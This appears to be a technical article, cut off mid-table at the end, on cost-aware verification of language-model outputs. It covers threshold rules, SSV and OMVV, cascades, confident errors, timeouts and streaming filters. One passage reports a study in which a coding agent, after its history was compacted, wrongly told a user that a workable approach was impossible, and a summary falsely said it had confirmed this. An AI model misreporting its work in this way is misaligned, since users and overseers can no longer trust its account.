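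Checking one summary took 17.7 seconds and cost $0.03 when GPT-5-mini did the final comparison, or 19.5 seconds and $0.13 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the language model also rate the importance of every sentence cost about six times as much. The cost of OmitEHR's language-model calls doesn't grow with the length of the record, because they never cover more than 100 sentences.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing which method had produced them.

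| Result | OmitEHR | Language model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The cheaper method did better, probably because past summaries show what clinicians at that hospital consider important. The clinicians disagreed with each other on about half of the 141 flags, so even experts don't share one standard for what a summary must include. They also didn't review any facts that the summary had covered, so we don't know how often they would confirm a false alarm.

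The review measured how many flags were right, but not how many omissions the system missed. Measuring that would have required clinicians to read whole records, at about 580 sentences per admission. The system can't flag anything outside its top 100 sentences, which on average contained only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini labeled as belonging in the summary. It may also learn to repeat clinicians' omissions, because a fact they usually leave out will rank low even when it matters.

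Karkehabadi and colleagues' method, COVERAGE-TRACE, tests for one named fact. It changes that fact in the source and measures how much less likely a language model then finds the same summary. For example, the source might state that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well. If the summary repeats the figure, changing the source to "nearly two thirds" should make the summary less likely. If the summary has only "a large share", the change should matter less. With *X* as the original source, *X*′ as the changed one and *S* as the summary, the effect is

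Δ = ℓ(*S* given *X*) − ℓ(*S* given *X*′),

where ℓ is the average log-probability the model gives to each token of the summary. A small Δ suggests an omission. Averaging over up to three different replacements makes the result more stable.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary contained a fact and the other left it out or made it vague. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a random summary with the omission gets a more suspicious score than a random one without the omission. Guessing gives 0.5. Four open models scored 0.764 to 0.825, and the best method that compared only texts scored 0.640. When the researchers applied each replacement to the wrong example, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the signal depends on the particular fact.

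The method also depends on wording. Replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in one source reversed the result, although the meaning had hardly changed. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such rewordings, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and someone has to name the fact in advance. A service that already knows which fact must appear can ask a judge whether the summary includes it. The text-only methods in the comparison used small or older models, so a current judge may well do better than 0.640.

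### Keeping the original within reach

Each line of a summary should point to its source, for example "Returns within 30 days (returns policy, section 4, version of 3 March)". The service also has to keep that version, because the policy may change. A checker can then open the passage and see from the sentences around it that sale items are final. Pointers don't help when the summary has no line on a subject, so the checker also needs a way to search the original.

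Checking against the full source often costs little more than checking against a summary. In the running example, suppose all 1,000 answers depend on the same 19,000-token document. Using a 2,000-token summary for the cheap check would save about $1.70 a day, less than the $5 lost if one more wrong answer is released. For the strong check on Fable 5.2, the summary would cut the daily input cost from $152 to $16, but storing the full document and reading it back at Anthropic's reduced rate costs about $3.80, before any storage fee. If every answer has its own source, a summary saves even less, since a model has to read each source to summarise it.

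The case for summaries is stronger with agents, because their histories may not fit in the context window. Saving the full history as well lets an agent recover details the summary left out. Chai and colleagues' system stores the history in the form the model has already processed and reloads the parts that seem relevant to the current step. On long programming tasks, this raised the success rate from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. The system requires running the model on one's own hardware.

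Saving the history in a file is simpler, but the agent has to know when to look there. Salle and colleagues tried this and included the file's location in the summary. It brought no clear gain on any of their benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one. The agents had little reason to consult the saved history on those tasks, since most of what they needed was in their working files.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a case where the agent did need its history. A user had asked why text copied from a terminal program came with stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out how to modify the program's copy function, but its history was compacted before it had written any code. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

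Woolford and Suzuki restarted this session repeatedly from just before the compaction. With no compaction, the agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 13 of 35 runs with an ordinary model-written summary, and in 12 of 35 with a popular tool that shortens the record by fixed rules. Their own tool kept everything the user and the agent had written to each other, listed the kinds of material it had removed, and let the agent search the full history. With that tool, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs.

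The tool also told the agent to treat statements from before the compaction as claims it still had to check. Without this guidance and the explanation of what was missing, the agent kept to its plan in 20 of 35 runs, a drop small enough to be due to chance. But the guidance changed what the agent looked for. With it, 8 of 37 searches were about the design or earlier decisions, and six of those returned the original plan, while none of the 37 searches without it were about the design. This is a single case and the researchers designed the winning tool, so it doesn't establish how much such guidance helps in general.

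The ordinary summaries also contained false conclusions. In 26 of 35 runs, the summary contained the unqualified claim that the agent couldn't modify the copy function, although the agent had already found a way. Agents often accepted this claim, and one wrote that it had confirmed the point earlier. But they sometimes tested the summary's account of how the program handled spaces, which they could check by running the program. A checker that sees "confirmed" in a summary should likewise look for the original test or passage, and treat the conclusion as unchecked if it can't find one.

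## Choosing which outputs get the expensive check

A cheap check with the right evidence gives each answer a score. The service can then release the answer, withhold it, or run the strong check and follow its verdict. It should choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

### The two-threshold rule

Let *w* be the calibrated probability that an answer is right, *c* the price of a strong check, *A* the loss from releasing a wrong answer and *R* the loss from withholding a right one. If the strong check never errs, the expected costs are:

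| Action | Expected cost | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | *A*(1 − *w*) | $5 × (1 − *w*) |
| Withhold | *Rw* | $1 × *w* |
| Strong check | *c* | $0.20 |

Releasing is cheaper than checking when *w* is above 1 − *c* ÷ *A*, and withholding is cheaper than checking when *w* is below *c* ÷ *R*. In the running example, the service should therefore release answers that score above 0.96, withhold those that score below 0.20, and send the rest to the strong check.

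The next table gives the daily cost of treating each group of answers in each way.

| Group | Release all | Withhold all | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score (700 answers, 99% right) | $35 | $693 | $140 |
| Middle score (280 answers, about 73% right) | $375 | $205 | $56 |
| Low score (20 answers, 10% right) | $90 | $2 | $4 |

The cheapest option is to release the high group, check the middle group and withhold the low group. This costs $95 a day, including $2 for the cheap checks, compared with $200 for checking everything and $500 for checking nothing. The service runs 280 strong checks, releases 7 wrong answers and withholds 2 right ones. Checking the high group too would catch the 7 wrong answers, but it would cost $140 and save $35.

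The thresholds depend on the loss from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer about a drug dose costs $500, the release threshold for such answers rises to 0.9996, and the service should check the whole high group. A service that handles several kinds of question can set a separate loss for each.

If the strong check is too expensive, there is no middle region. Releasing and withholding have the same expected cost when *w* is *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*). In the example, this happens when *w* is about 0.83, and the expected cost is 83 cents, so a strong check that costs more than 83 cents is never worth buying. Human review takes 10 minutes, which costs $5 at $30 an hour, too much for these answers. Raising the loss from a wrong answer wouldn't change this, because withholding an answer never loses more than $1. Human review is worthwhile only when releasing a wrong answer and withholding a right one are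 both expensive.

When there aren't enough strong checks for the whole middle region, the service should start with the answers near 0.83, where a check saves the most, 63 cents after subtracting its price. At 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty, a check saves only 30 cents, because the service could instead withhold the answer at an expected loss of 50 cents.

### Selective Strong Verification

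This rule needs calibrated scores and known losses. Kiyani and colleagues prove a version of it, then give an algorithm called Selective Strong Verification (SSV) that needs neither.

In their theorem, a policy assigns each score one of three actions: accept, reject or run the strong check. The best policy minimises

share of outputs sent to the strong check + *λ*₁ × false-accept rate + *λ*₂ × false-reject rate,

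where *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights that the developer chooses. If the scores are calibrated and a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the best policy has two thresholds:

lower = (1 − *e*) ÷ *λ*₂ and upper = 1 − *e* ÷ *λ*₁,

provided that the lower one doesn't exceed the upper. The proof compares the cost of the three actions at each score, as above. In the running example *λ*₁ is 2.5, because releasing all the wrong answers would lose 50 cents per answer served, the price of two and a half strong checks. In the same way *λ*₂ is 4.5, and the thresholds come out at 0.20 and 0.96 again.

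The theorem also shows how much a sharp check can save. Measured in strong checks, the lowest achievable cost per output is the average of

min{1, (*λ*₁ ÷ *e*)(1 − *w*), (*λ*₂ ÷ (1 − *e*))*w*}.

In the running example this average is 0.465, or 9.3 cents per answer, which gives the $93 a day found above, excluding the cost of the cheap checks. If a calibrated check gave every answer a score of 0.9, the minimum would always be 1 and every answer would need a strong check.

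SSV drops the assumption of calibration and learns the thresholds as it runs. The developer sets a target false-accept rate *α* and a target false-reject rate *β*. For each output, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Run the cheap check and compare its score with the current thresholds.
2. If the score is between the thresholds, run the strong check.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, accept the output, but with a small probability run the strong check instead. If the score is below the lower threshold, reject the output, with the same exception.
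4. If the strong check ran, follow its verdict and adjust the thresholds.

When the strong check finds a wrong output, the upper threshold changes by

*η*(*b* − *α*) ÷ *q*.

Here *b* is 1 if the output scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise, *η* is a step size, and *q* is the probability that the algorithm ran the strong check on an output in that region. Suppose *α* is 10%, *η* is 0.01 and the algorithm checks one in ten of the outputs above the threshold. A wrong output found there raises the threshold by 0.09. A wrong output in the middle region, where *q* is 1, lowers it by 0.001. Dividing by *q* makes each error found above the threshold count as ten, because the algorithm misses about nine others for each one it finds. The threshold settles where about 10% of wrong outputs score above it. Right outputs adjust the lower threshold in the same way, and the algorithm keeps the two from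 crossing.

The random strong checks in step 3 are essential. Without them, an upper threshold that started too low would stay too low, because the algorithm would accept almost everything and detect almost no wrong outputs. In the running example, randomly checking 5% of the high group would add 35 strong checks a day, which would cost $7.

### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the false-accept rate is at most *α* + Δ, where

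Δ = (1 + 2*η* ÷ *q*) ÷ (*ηN*) + √(2 ln(4 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (*Nq*)) + ln(4 ÷ *δ*) ÷ (3*Nq*).

*N* is the number of wrong outputs so far and *q* is now the smallest probability of a random strong check. The false-reject rate has the same bound, with *β* in place of *α* and *N* as the number of right outputs. The result needs no assumptions about the questions, the model or the cheap check, and the questions may change over time.

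However, Δ is large until many wrong outputs have arrived. With a step size of 0.05, random checks on 10% of outputs and a *δ* of 5%, Δ is greater than 1 after a day of the running example, which has 100 wrong answers, so the guarantee doesn't limit the false-accept rate at all. After 100 days, Δ is about 0.10, so a target of 7% guarantees a false-accept rate of no more than 17%. The final rates in the experiments were much closer to their targets, between 4.3% and 5.4% when both targets were 5%, although the researchers had set the step sizes and starting thresholds separately for each task and difficulty level.

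The guarantee doesn't limit the number of strong checks. Even with an inaccurate cheap check, the algorithm can meet both targets by sending nearly everything to the strong check. The guarantee also doesn't determine the share of released answers that are wrong, which depends on how often the model is wrong. In the running example, a false-accept rate of 7% means that about 0.8% of released answers are wrong, but if the model got half its answers wrong, the same rate would mean about 6.5%.

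### Results on Sudoku and mathematics

Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small, four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, proposed one digit at a time, and a DeepSeek model estimated the probability that the digit was right. The strong check was a program that compared the digit with the puzzle's solution.

| Procedure | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
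|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 1%, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks than checking every digit and solved almost as many puzzles. Most of the benefit came from the first two strong checks per puzzle. Raising the average from zero to 2.06 checks per puzzle increased the share solved by 8.5 percentage points, while the next 3.26 checks added only 2.1 points.

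The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. SSV solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. The weak check was less decisive on these problems, with scores an average of 0.358 away from 0.5, compared with 0.467 on easy problems. The maximum possible distance is 0.5. A developer can compute this average distance in advance to judge how much selective checking is likely to save.

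In both experiments the strong check used the answer key, which a live service wouldn't have. The results therefore show how well SSV distributes strong checks, but a real strong check would cost more and sometimes be wrong.

### Choosing among several cheap checks

A service may have several cheap checks, and the best one may depend on the question. Hajihashemi and Shen extend SSV to this case with an algorithm called OMVV (Online Multi-Verifier Verification). OMVV gives each cheap check its own pair of thresholds and a weight, and for each output it picks one check at random in proportion to the weights. It then estimates a loss for every check:

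loss = *λ* × (score − truth)² + (1 − *λ*) × price.

The truth is 1 if the output passes the strong check and 0 if it fails, and *λ* sets how much accuracy matters relative to price. OMVV lowers a check's weight more when its loss is higher, so it gradually shifts towards checks that are accurate for their price. OMVV can calculate the accuracy term only for the check it picked, and only when the strong check also ran, so it scales that term up to compensate for the missing observations.

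OMVV also adjusts the scores. On MATH, the two weak checks gave even wrong answers an average raw score of about 0.83 or 0.84. OMVV uses a formula fitted to past strong checks to combine an answer's raw score with the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agree with it.

In the tests, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each question, and both error targets were 20%. The cheap checks were two small Qwen models that cost 10% and 20% as much as the strong check. The table compares OMVV with running SSV on each cheap check alone. It gives the cost per answer checked as a share of the price of a strong check.

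| Questions | False accepts: smaller model | Larger model | OMVV | Cost: smaller model | Larger model | OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Trivia | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

OMVV solved about 3 to 10.5 percentage points more problems than the better single check. On MATH, the probability of picking the cheaper model fell from 0.55 on easy problems to 0.19 on hard ones.

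Both single checks missed the false-accept target on all four sets. SSV's guarantee allows this on short runs, and each set had only 200 to 600 problems. Some of OMVV's lead probably comes from the agreement signal, which SSV doesn't use. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to the combination of routing, score adjustment and selective strong checks, so it isn't clear how much routing alone would achieve.

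Choosing among cheap checks by price also matters less when they all cost very little. In the running example, the cheap check costs 1% as much as the strong one, so a second cheap check is worth adding only if it is more accurate on some questions. A live service that uses OMVV should also reject an accepted answer when a random strong check finds it wrong, as SSV does. OMVV adjusts its thresholds but still accepts the answer.

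### Predicting which check will help

A low score suggests that an answer is wrong, but not which check could repair it. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, train a classifier to choose between three levels of checking for questions about company reports:

- No check, which returns the model's answer.
- A light check, which keeps the answer unless it finds an obvious slip, such as a wrongly copied value.
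- A full re-solution, which answers the question from the report without seeing the first answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator and then compares the two answers.

To create training data, they ran all three levels on each training question and recorded whether the final answer was right and how many tokens it took. The best level for a question is the one with the highest value of

(1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0) − *λ* × token cost.

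The classifier learns to predict this level from features available before any check runs. Some features describe the question and the report, such as the number of time periods mentioned or the size of the table. Others describe the answer, including its unit and the model's stated confidence. The most specific features are warning signs, such as an answer that isn't a percentage when the question requires one, or a formula with no numbers listed for it.

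Jenq and Shen tested this on FinQA, a public set of financial questions, with six models from the GPT and Qwen families. For all six, the classifier's choices gave a better trade-off between accuracy and token use than applying one level of checking to everything. These choices generally beat the light check and came close to the full re-solution's accuracy with fewer tokens. In some settings they matched or exceeded that accuracy, perhaps because re-solving every question sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Models that were already accurate gained mainly from skipping unnecessary checks, and weaker models gained more from repairs.

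The curves show somewhat better results than a service should expect. For each model, Jenq and Shen trained four kinds of classifier at 26 values of *λ* and drew the curve through the best results on the test questions. A service would have to choose one classifier before seeing such results.

Copying this design to decide what to withhold also creates a problem. If none of the three levels produces a right answer, the one that uses the fewest tokens gets the highest value, so the classifier learns to leave such questions unchecked. That saves tokens when the only aim is to repair answers, but it releases the errors that are hardest to fix. A service that can withhold answers should also give credit in its training labels for detecting errors that no check can repair.

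### Letting the cheap check make only one kind of decision

Sometimes a cheap check is reliable when it reports a pass or when it reports a fail, but not both. The simplest way to use such a check is as the first stage of a cascade, which runs checks from cheapest to most expensive and stops at the first confident verdict.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, built a cascade to check reports by AI agents that search the web. They split each report into claims and retrieve passages that may support them. A small model trained to compare a claim with a passage checks each claim first. If it labels a claim as supported with a score above 0.99, the cascade accepts that verdict. Every other claim goes to a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the small model can accept a claim but never reject one.

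They tested the cascade on two sets of claims with known labels, FEVER (general facts from Wikipedia) and SciFact-Open (scientific claims).

| Result | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 659 | 279 |
| Settled by the small model | 261 | 111 |
| Share of those that were wrong | 1.5% | 9.9% |
| Accuracy of the whole cascade | 94.0% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of the language model alone | 93.3% | 85.9% |

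The cascade avoided about 40% of the language-model calls. It was more accurate by only about five claims on FEVER and one on SciFact-Open, so it is safer to conclude only that skipping those calls did not reduce accuracy.

The small model's scores do not give the probability that its verdicts are right. On FEVER, its verdicts were right 86% of the time at scores of 0.95 to 0.99, and 68% of the time at 0.90 to 0.95, although the lower band had only 25 claims. At the running example's prices, a service should release a claim unchecked only if the claim has at least a 96% chance of being right. Scores above 0.99 met that standard on FEVER, which covers general facts, but not on SciFact-Open, which covers scientific claims, so a developer who used the same threshold for both would let through too many errors in the scientific claims.

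A cascade can also work the other way, with a cheap check that may only reject. This suits research mathematics, where only an expert can confirm a new proof and valid proofs are rare. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, reject as many invalid solutions as possible while limiting the share of valid ones lost. If a share *p* of solutions is valid, and the cheap check rejects a share *t* of the invalid ones and *f* of the valid ones, then

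expert reviews per valid solution kept = 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *f*)).

OSVerify has a model search the solution for possible errors, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts. The model then judges each suspected error separately, and OSVerify rejects the solution if at least one seems serious enough to invalidate it. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with at most 5% of valid solutions wrongly rejected, OSVerify rejected 70.4% of invalid solutions, compared with 38.4% for a vote among repeated judgements by the same model. Training the model to judge suspected errors raised OSVerify's rate to 89.6%. If 5% of solutions were valid, an expert would have to review about 13 solutions to find each valid one after the vote, 7 after OSVerify and 3 after the trained version.

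Across all of Nie and colleagues' benchmarks, OSVerify reduced expert reviews of invalid solutions by 46% on average, or 57% with training. However, they set the thresholds using the benchmarks' own labels, so a live system could lose more than 5% of valid solutions. When they allowed no valid solutions to be lost, the untrained version based on the open model gpt-oss-120b could not reject any solutions to the Putnam problems.

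### Choosing steps within a longer task

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and the same choice arises at each step. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a coding agent's next action. If the score is high, the agent takes the action; otherwise it proposes alternatives and the small model picks the best.

| Procedure | Tasks solved | Steps checked | Cost |
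|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.5% | none | 1.00 |
| Agent's own model compares alternatives at every step | 75.3% | 100% | 3.35 |
| Untrained small model does so at every step | 76.4% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Trained small model, low-scoring steps only | 77.2% | 3.4% | 1.09 |

The results varied by about a percentage point, so the differences in tasks solved are uncertain, and the cost figures exclude running the small model. But checking every step clearly cost much more without solving more tasks. In a preliminary test, checking only the steps that close out a task, which were 4% of all steps, worked slightly better than checking every step, but checking at regular intervals didn't bring the same benefit.

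Rules can remove some candidates before any model scores them. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) describes a method that first discards steps in a mathematical argument that contain an undefined symbol or contradict a known constraint. A learned score ranks the remaining steps, and the number that go to the expensive check depends on how uncertain the choice seems. On MATH, the method was more accurate than the standard search methods it was compared with and used 44% fewer expensive checks.

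### Confident errors

All these methods save money by usually skipping the strong check on outputs with high scores, so they miss most wrong answers that score high. Using the rule means accepting a few such errors, like the 7 in the running example. They become a serious problem when something causes the cheap check to give high scores to many wrong answers at once.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate what happens when nine AI workers vote on a yes-or-no question and the size of the majority is the score. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all nine receive the same bad evidence and are wrong far more often. The strong check is wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the share of wrong final verdicts under three ways of choosing the same number of cases to check.

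| Workers' error rate with bad evidence | Cases checked | Closest votes first | Random cases | Largest expected gain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 24% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the second row, choosing the closest votes is worse than choosing at random because all nine workers often make the same mistake. Bad evidence leads to a unanimous wrong vote in 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9%, of all cases. Good evidence leads to a unanimous right vote in 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or about 12.1%. So about 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, and the unanimous cases are the ones to check first.

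This is a mathematical model, and real workers' error rates won't be so regular. But it shows that the mistake is treating a unanimous vote as nearly certain to be right. If the service had measured that unanimous verdicts are right 76% of the time, it could have scored them 0.76, and the two-threshold rule would have sent them to the strong check at the running example's prices. Measuring this requires running the strong check on unanimous votes, which a service that checks only close votes never does.

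The strong check also needs evidence of its own. When Krishnamaneni and Kurni assume that bad evidence always misleads the strong check too, checking every case gives 11.8% wrong verdicts, slightly more than the 11.6% from accepting every majority. (Both figures are for workers who are wrong 80% of the time with bad evidence.)

### Averages that hide a weak group

A threshold that works well on average can still fail for one kind of question. Suppose 50 of the 700 high-scoring answers in the running example are about tax, and 6 of the 7 errors are among them. Then only 88% of the tax answers are right, and checking all 50 would cost $10 and prevent $30 in losses. The 99% accuracy across all 700 answers doesn't show this. SSV has the same weakness because, as Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge, its decisions depend only on the score and its guarantee controls only the average over all outputs.

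The obvious remedy is to measure each kind of question separately, but that takes many labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels a service would need to certify that at least 90% of released outputs in a group are right. The calculation allows a 5% chance that any certificate is wrong and aims for each group to have an 80% chance of being certified.

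| Groups | True share right in each group | Labelled outputs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 179 |
| 50 | 95% | 450 |
| 50 | 91% | 13,407 |

Dividing the outputs into 50 groups increases the number of labels needed per group about two and a half times, for a total of 22,500. A group only slightly above the target needs far more, because distinguishing 91% from 90% takes a very large sample. A service with few labels should therefore begin with the groups where errors would do the most harm, and combine groups it expects to perform similarly. Priye and colleagues developed a method for choosing which groups to combine, but its median advantage over a simple method based on random ordering was zero.

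A service can set a higher release threshold for groups too small to measure, or send all outputs in those groups to the strong check. In the example, checking all 50 tax answers costs only $10 a day.

### Thresholds that go stale

Thresholds also become outdated when the questions, the model or the cheap check changes. Suppose harder questions arrive in the running example, and the share of right answers in the high group falls from 99% to 95%. The scores look the same, but the group now contains 35 wrong answers instead of 7. Releasing the group unchecked would lose $175 a day, more than the $140 it would cost to check it.

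A threshold sometimes works on new material. Dip and colleagues set theirs on competition mathematics and applied it unchanged to grade-school problems, where it avoided the harmful flips caused by checking everything. But the grade-school problems were easier, and moving a threshold to easier problems is safer than moving it to harder ones. If problems get harder while the cheap check's confidence scores stay high, more errors will get through.

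The random strong checks in SSV and OMVV can detect such a change, but slowly. With random checks on 5% of the high group, the service in the example would find about one wrong answer every three days before the change and nearly two a day after it. A later section explains how to estimate error rates from such samples. Developers who expect a change, such as a new model version, can increase the random checks or send every answer to the strong check until they have enough results to set new thresholds.

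*CURVE*, a method for controlling the cost of reasoning, adjusts its thresholds without labels. It estimates risk from indirect signals and gives more weight to checkers that agree with one another. This helps when no strong check is available, but the method would also give more weight to checkers that agree because they share a mistake.

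## Keeping checks within a time limit

The two-threshold rule compares prices and losses, but it leaves out the time customers spend waiting. In the running example, every answer goes through the 1-second cheap check, and the 280 answers with middle scores then go through the 60-second strong check. Checking therefore adds an average of

1 + 0.28 × 60 = 17.8 seconds.

The average wait is 17.8 seconds, but 72% of customers wait 1 second and 28% wait 61. A developer who looked only at the average might promise answers within 20 seconds, and would then break that promise for more than a quarter of customers. The percentiles show the problem, since the median wait is 1 second and the 90th percentile is 61 seconds. Engineers call the delay in the slowest cases tail latency.

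Tail latency matters more when one task needs several answers. If an AI agent takes ten steps and each has a 28% chance of needing the strong check, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%. Queues add further delay. Suppose 300 questions arrive evenly over an hour and the service can run only one strong check at a time. About 84 answers need one, and the checks take 84 minutes in total, so a customer who asks at the end of the hour may wait about 24 minutes.

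The two-threshold rule can account for waiting if the developer assigns it a cost in money. Suppose a one-minute wait costs the service 10 cents on average because some customers give up. A strong check then costs 30 cents in all, and the thresholds move from 0.20 and 0.96 to 0.30 and 0.94. For the middle group, the strong check saves about 53 cents per answer compared with withholding. If a one-minute wait cost more than that, the service would do better to withhold those answers.

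### Saving money and saving time

If an answer contains ten claims and each takes 6 seconds to check, checking them one after another takes a minute. Checking them all at once takes 6 seconds and costs the same. However, the customer has to wait for the slowest check. With one of the citation checkers described earlier, one call in ten took about 20 seconds or more. If such delays were independent, about 65% of ten-claim answers would have at least one delay that long.

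Running checks in parallel costs the same as running them one after another only if the service would have run all of them anyway. In the running example, starting the cheap and strong checks together would save customers in the middle group one second but raise the daily bill for strong checks from $56 to $200.

The same conflict arises when a model works longer on an answer. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32B reasoning model on competition mathematics. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens than a majority vote over separate attempts, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. The vote is faster because the attempts can run side by side, while a model must write one long argument token by token. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts tokens and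 seconds separately when choosing a method for each question.

Batch processing at Anthropic's half-price rate would cut the cost of the 280 strong checks from $56 to $28 a day, but the customer would probably have read the answer or left before the verdict arrived.

### What the user has seen when a check fails

A check can run before the user sees anything, while the text is appearing, or after release.

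| Placement | Wait before the first words | What the user may have read or done |
|---|---|---|
| Before display | The whole answer and the whole check | Nothing |
| During streaming, with each chunk checked first | The first chunk and its check | Read earlier chunks that passed |
| During streaming, with text shown at once | No added wait | Read the faulty passage and some text after it |
| After release | No added wait | Read, copied or forwarded the answer, or acted on it |

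Microsoft offers both kinds of streaming check for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service. Its filters look for harmful or copied text and don't test whether statements are true, but a check for errors could be timed either way. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the default mode holds text in a buffer, checks it, and displays it in chunks. The asynchronous mode displays each token immediately and runs the filters alongside. If a filter finds a violation, the stream stops, and Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text.

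In one of Microsoft's sample responses, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends about 990 characters before the filter flags the lyrics as protected material. Microsoft's copyright commitment to customers may not cover text that a filter flags late. The customer also pays for the tokens generated before the stream stops.

When Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous mode, customers had to apply for approval to use it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists the mode as open to all customers. *Content streaming* recommends the default mode for chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools, where the application can remove text already on the screen. The asynchronous filter also reports how far it has checked, so an application could show the text beyond that point in grey.

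Developers may switch filter modes just to make text appear faster. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, lists slow, chunked delivery as an issue and relays users' advice to choose the asynchronous filter. Developers who follow that advice must also handle text that fails the filter after someone has read it.

Checking during streaming also can't catch every error early. A checker can test a line of arithmetic as soon as the model writes it, but it can't tell whether an answer leaves out an important exception until the answer is complete.

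Checking every output before display is easier when the check needs little computing. Anthropic reports that the first generation of its harmful-content classifiers increased computing by 23.7%, while the new generation adds about 1%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more computing, the same cascade design as in the running example. The percentages measure computing, not delay, so a service still has to time such a check.

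Checking after release works only if a correction can still prevent most of the harm. Suppose the service releases the middle group at once, runs the strong check afterwards and corrects the 75 wrong answers. If corrections prevent a share *k* of the loss, the daily cost is

$56 + $375 × (1 − *k*).

Withholding the whole group costs $205, so releasing first is cheaper only if corrections prevent more than about 60% of the loss. They may well prevent that much if the output is a report that a client will read tomorrow, but probably won't if a customer has already closed the chat.

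### When a check times out

If a check doesn't finish in time, the service can release the output anyway (fail open) or hold it back (fail closed). Microsoft's filter fails open, so if it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. In Microsoft's sample response, the status code is 200, which normally means success, and an error object carries the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft tells developers to look for this object. A program that reads only the status code would treat the text as filtered.

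Failing open keeps a service running during an outage, and failing closed stops unchecked errors from getting out. When a strong check times out, the service must either release or withhold the answer without its result, so the choice should depend on the cheap check's score. In the running example, the service should release an answer after a timeout only if the score is above 0.83. If 14 strong checks on typical middle-group answers time out in a day, releasing all the answers loses about $19 and withholding them loses about $10.

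Even this may overestimate the answers' accuracy, because long or difficult answers may take longer to check and also be wrong more often than their scores suggest. A developer can find out by letting a sample of timed-out checks finish and counting the errors.

The software should never record a timeout as a pass, because a timeout gives no evidence that the output is right. Suppose the strong check is down for a day and the software records every timeout as a pass. The service releases all 280 middle-group answers, including 75 wrong ones, and loses $375. Its records show that every strong check passed that day, which looks like an improvement. An algorithm that learns its thresholds from strong checks, such as SSV, would also treat the 75 wrong answers as right. The software should give timeouts a separate status and replace that status only when a real verdict arrives.

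### Stopping early

A system can also save time by stopping once the result seems settled. Prakash (2026) tested this in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models*, using 2,495 claims about numbers (QuanTemp) and 200 political claims (ClaimDecomp). For each claim, a small 3B model wrote up to 15 arguments, each ending in a verdict. A second 3B model scored how well each argument supported its verdict, and the system chose the verdict with the highest score.

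The early-stopping version compared the verdicts' scores after each argument. It stopped once it had at least three usable arguments and the leading verdict's score was at least 0.15 ahead of the runner-up's. If every argument so far had reached the same verdict, it waited for five usable arguments.

| Result | QuanTemp: all 15 | QuanTemp: early stopping | ClaimDecomp: all 15 | ClaimDecomp: early stopping |
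|---|---|---|---|---|
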